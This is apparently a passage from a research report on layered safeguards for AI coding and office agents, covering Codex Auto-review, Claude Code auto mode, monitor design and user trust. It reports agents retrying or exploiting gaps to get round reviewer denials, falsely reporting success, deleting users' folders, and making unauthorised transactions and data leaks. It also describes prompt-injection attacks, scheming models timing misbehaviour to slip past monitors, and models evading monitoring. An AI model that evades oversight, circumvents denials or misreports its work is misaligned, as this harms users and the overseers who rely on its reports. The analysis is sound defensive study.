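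Codex's agent and its reviewer are separate models from the same developer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of the reviewer, which used GPT-5.4 Thinking. They argue that separating the roles matters because the agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat a boundary as an obstacle. The reviewer has no task to finish, which removes one cause of shared failure, but two models with similar training could still accept the same false claim.

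In OpenAI's tests with synthetic injections, Auto-review denied 99.3% of the harmful actions, whereas the Trajectory Labs figures suggest that about 69% of the attacks that misled Sol were then stopped. If attacks that mislead Sol also tend to mislead Auto-review, that would produce a gap like this, because the second figure counts only those attacks. The gap could also reflect the types of attack counted, since the 99.3% covers three types and the rate falls to 90.2% when deletion and tampering are included. Auto-review also examines only actions that would leave the sandbox, so some attacks may never have reached it. Testing a reviewer from another developer would help to separate these explanations, but neither test did so.

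Similar models do not always share their errors. In tests by Jing and colleagues, a larger Qwen model caught almost every wrong approval by a smaller one, but the larger model was more capable and had the complete policy.

### Shared inputs and shared policies

Two unrelated models can fail together if both read the attacker's text. Xiang and colleagues point to AgentArmor, which blocks forbidden data flows but relies on a language model to identify them. That model reads raw web pages and emails, so text that misleads the agent could also cause it to miss a forbidden flow.

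Claude Code's auto mode avoids this by hiding tool results from its classifier, but the agent and the classifier can still both miss an attack that doesn't rely on persuasive text. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger used files prepared in advance to make an ordinary-looking command run hostile code. Rehberger reported that it worked 80% of the time. The agent never obeyed a planted instruction, so some readers disputed that this was prompt injection. In a few runs, the agent noticed the compromise and tried to stop the hostile program, but auto mode blocked the attempt. The formula at the start of this section leaves out the harm done when a guardrail prevents the model from repairing damage.

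A mistake in the policy can defeat any number of checks. Suppose the company's written policy wrongly lists Alice as entitled to everything in the finance folder. The system prompt, the classifier's instructions, the flow labels and the alerts on outgoing mail all follow that policy, and all of them allow the redundancy discussion to reach her. If the policy is wrong with probability q, and each of k checks otherwise misses independently with probability m, the chance that all of them miss is

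q + (1 − q)mᵏ

With q = 1% and m = 10%, one check misses 10.9% of harmful actions, two miss 2.0% and three miss 1.1%. More checks can't bring the figure below 1%. After the third check, the company would gain more from having a second person read the policy than from adding another check.

### When the model chooses its moment

A careless model makes mistakes regardless of the guardrail, but a misaligned one could wait to misbehave until the guardrail is likely to miss it. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not protect against this. A scheming model could write a request that looks harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions.

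Progress in training can therefore lower the first factor in the formula while raising the second. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to carry out sabotage, and that it was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring in those tests, so they measure what it can do, not how often it would try. Still, a monitor that worked well on Sol may miss a larger share of Astra's rarer attempts.

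### How each layer can make the other's task easier

The layers can also be designed to help each other, which Xiang and colleagues call co-design. A model that reads arbitrary text and can use any tool has to resist every possible attack. If the surrounding software restricts what it reads and decides, developers can train the model for a much narrower task, such as judging whether a proposed change of plan fits the user's request.

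One of their proposals would work like this in the auditor task:

1. The assistant reads a customer's email that contains an instruction to copy in Bob.
2. Before acting, the assistant has to write out every instruction it intends to follow.
3. Ordinary software searches for each instruction in the manager's request and in the outside material.
4. It finds "copy in Bob" only in the customer's email, so it blocks the instruction or asks the manager.

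The model now only has to report the instruction, rather than judge whether it is malicious, and Xiang and colleagues expect this to be easier to train. They have not shown that it is, and an attacker could try to make the model follow an instruction without reporting it. The software could also stop the assistant from using anything else in that email, whereas a model trained only to ignore instructions might still use the rest.

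In another proposal, the model writes a validation check before it reads a page. If a user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the check might accept only a number from the revenue cell of the right table. Text planted elsewhere on the page then doesn't affect the answer, though a false number in the cell still would.

Guardrails can also make an honest model more useful. In the 25 trials by Sohail and Haider, the agent completed 23 tasks with all safety layers on and 17 with some of them off. When a request was malformed, the full system returned a specific error that the model could correct. With those layers off, the model retried after generic errors or falsely reported success. This suggests that blocking a request does not have to stop the agent from completing its task.

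Blocking works much better if the model accepts a refusal. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 720 would have left the sandbox, and Auto-review denied 7. Codex continued by a safer route in 4 of those 7 cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3.

A guardrail is more likely to fail when a model keeps trying to get past it. OpenAI tested for this persistence by starting agents just after Auto-review had denied an action and told them not to attempt anything similar. Sol tried to get round the denial in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and in 0.3% it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. Astra never tried to get round the denial. When the obstacle was an ordinary warning or access error, Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after it had finished training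 Astra, so Astra could not have been trained on them, but most of the situations were low-stakes.

Other results from the same system card suggest that a better model leaves less for a second layer to catch. In simulated office work, OpenAI gave the models a policy on when to stop and ask for the user's approval. The table shows how often the models caused an unintended harmful outcome.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
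|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy cut Sol's overall rate by more than half but Astra's by only about an eighth, and it did not reduce Astra's data leaks. A model can ask for approval only if it recognises that an action needs it, so the policy is probably least useful for the mistakes that a careful model still makes. A fixed rule on where data may go does not depend on that recognition.

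### Whether safeguards lead people to grant more access

A common objection to visible safeguards is that people respond to them by taking more risks. If a company gives its agent more data and less supervision because it trusts the guardrail, the total harm could stay the same or rise.

Both companies present their reviewers as a reason to supervise less. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval, and that the reviewer makes OpenAI more confident in long unattended runs. They hope agents will eventually have the same permissions as employees. Anthropic says auto mode makes it practical to leave Claude running for hours, and that teams using it complete about 25% more proposed code changes. One customer, the self-driving company Nuro, runs research agents overnight.

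But many users had already granted broad access without a reviewer. About half of Claude Code users had their own shell rules in June 2026, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Trębacz and colleagues also found that frequent approval requests led users to turn off Codex's protections altogether. Turning them off can cause damage even without an attacker. In July, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said that GPT-5.6 had mistakenly deleted some users' home folders, most commonly when they ran it with full access and no sandbox or Auto-review (quoted in Willison, 2026).

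Neither set of figures settles the objection, because users chose their own settings and the 25% measures output, not access. A direct test would give similar users the same agent, tell only some of them about the safeguard, and compare the permissions the two groups grant.

Still, the size of the safeguard's effect shows how much extra use would cancel it. If every run carries the same risk, total harm is proportional to

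number of runs × P(attempt) × P(miss | attempt)

In the Trajectory Labs test, Codex's protections cut successful attacks by a factor of about 3.3, so users who exposed the agent to hostile content 3.3 times as often would suffer as many successful attacks as they would without the protections. For the Opus 4.8 browser agent, the factor was 63. This calculation leaves out the damage each failure does. When an agent moves from test data to the customer ledger, each leak becomes far more serious, even if the agent runs no more often. Rehberger advises keeping passwords and cloud credentials away from unattended agents altogether.
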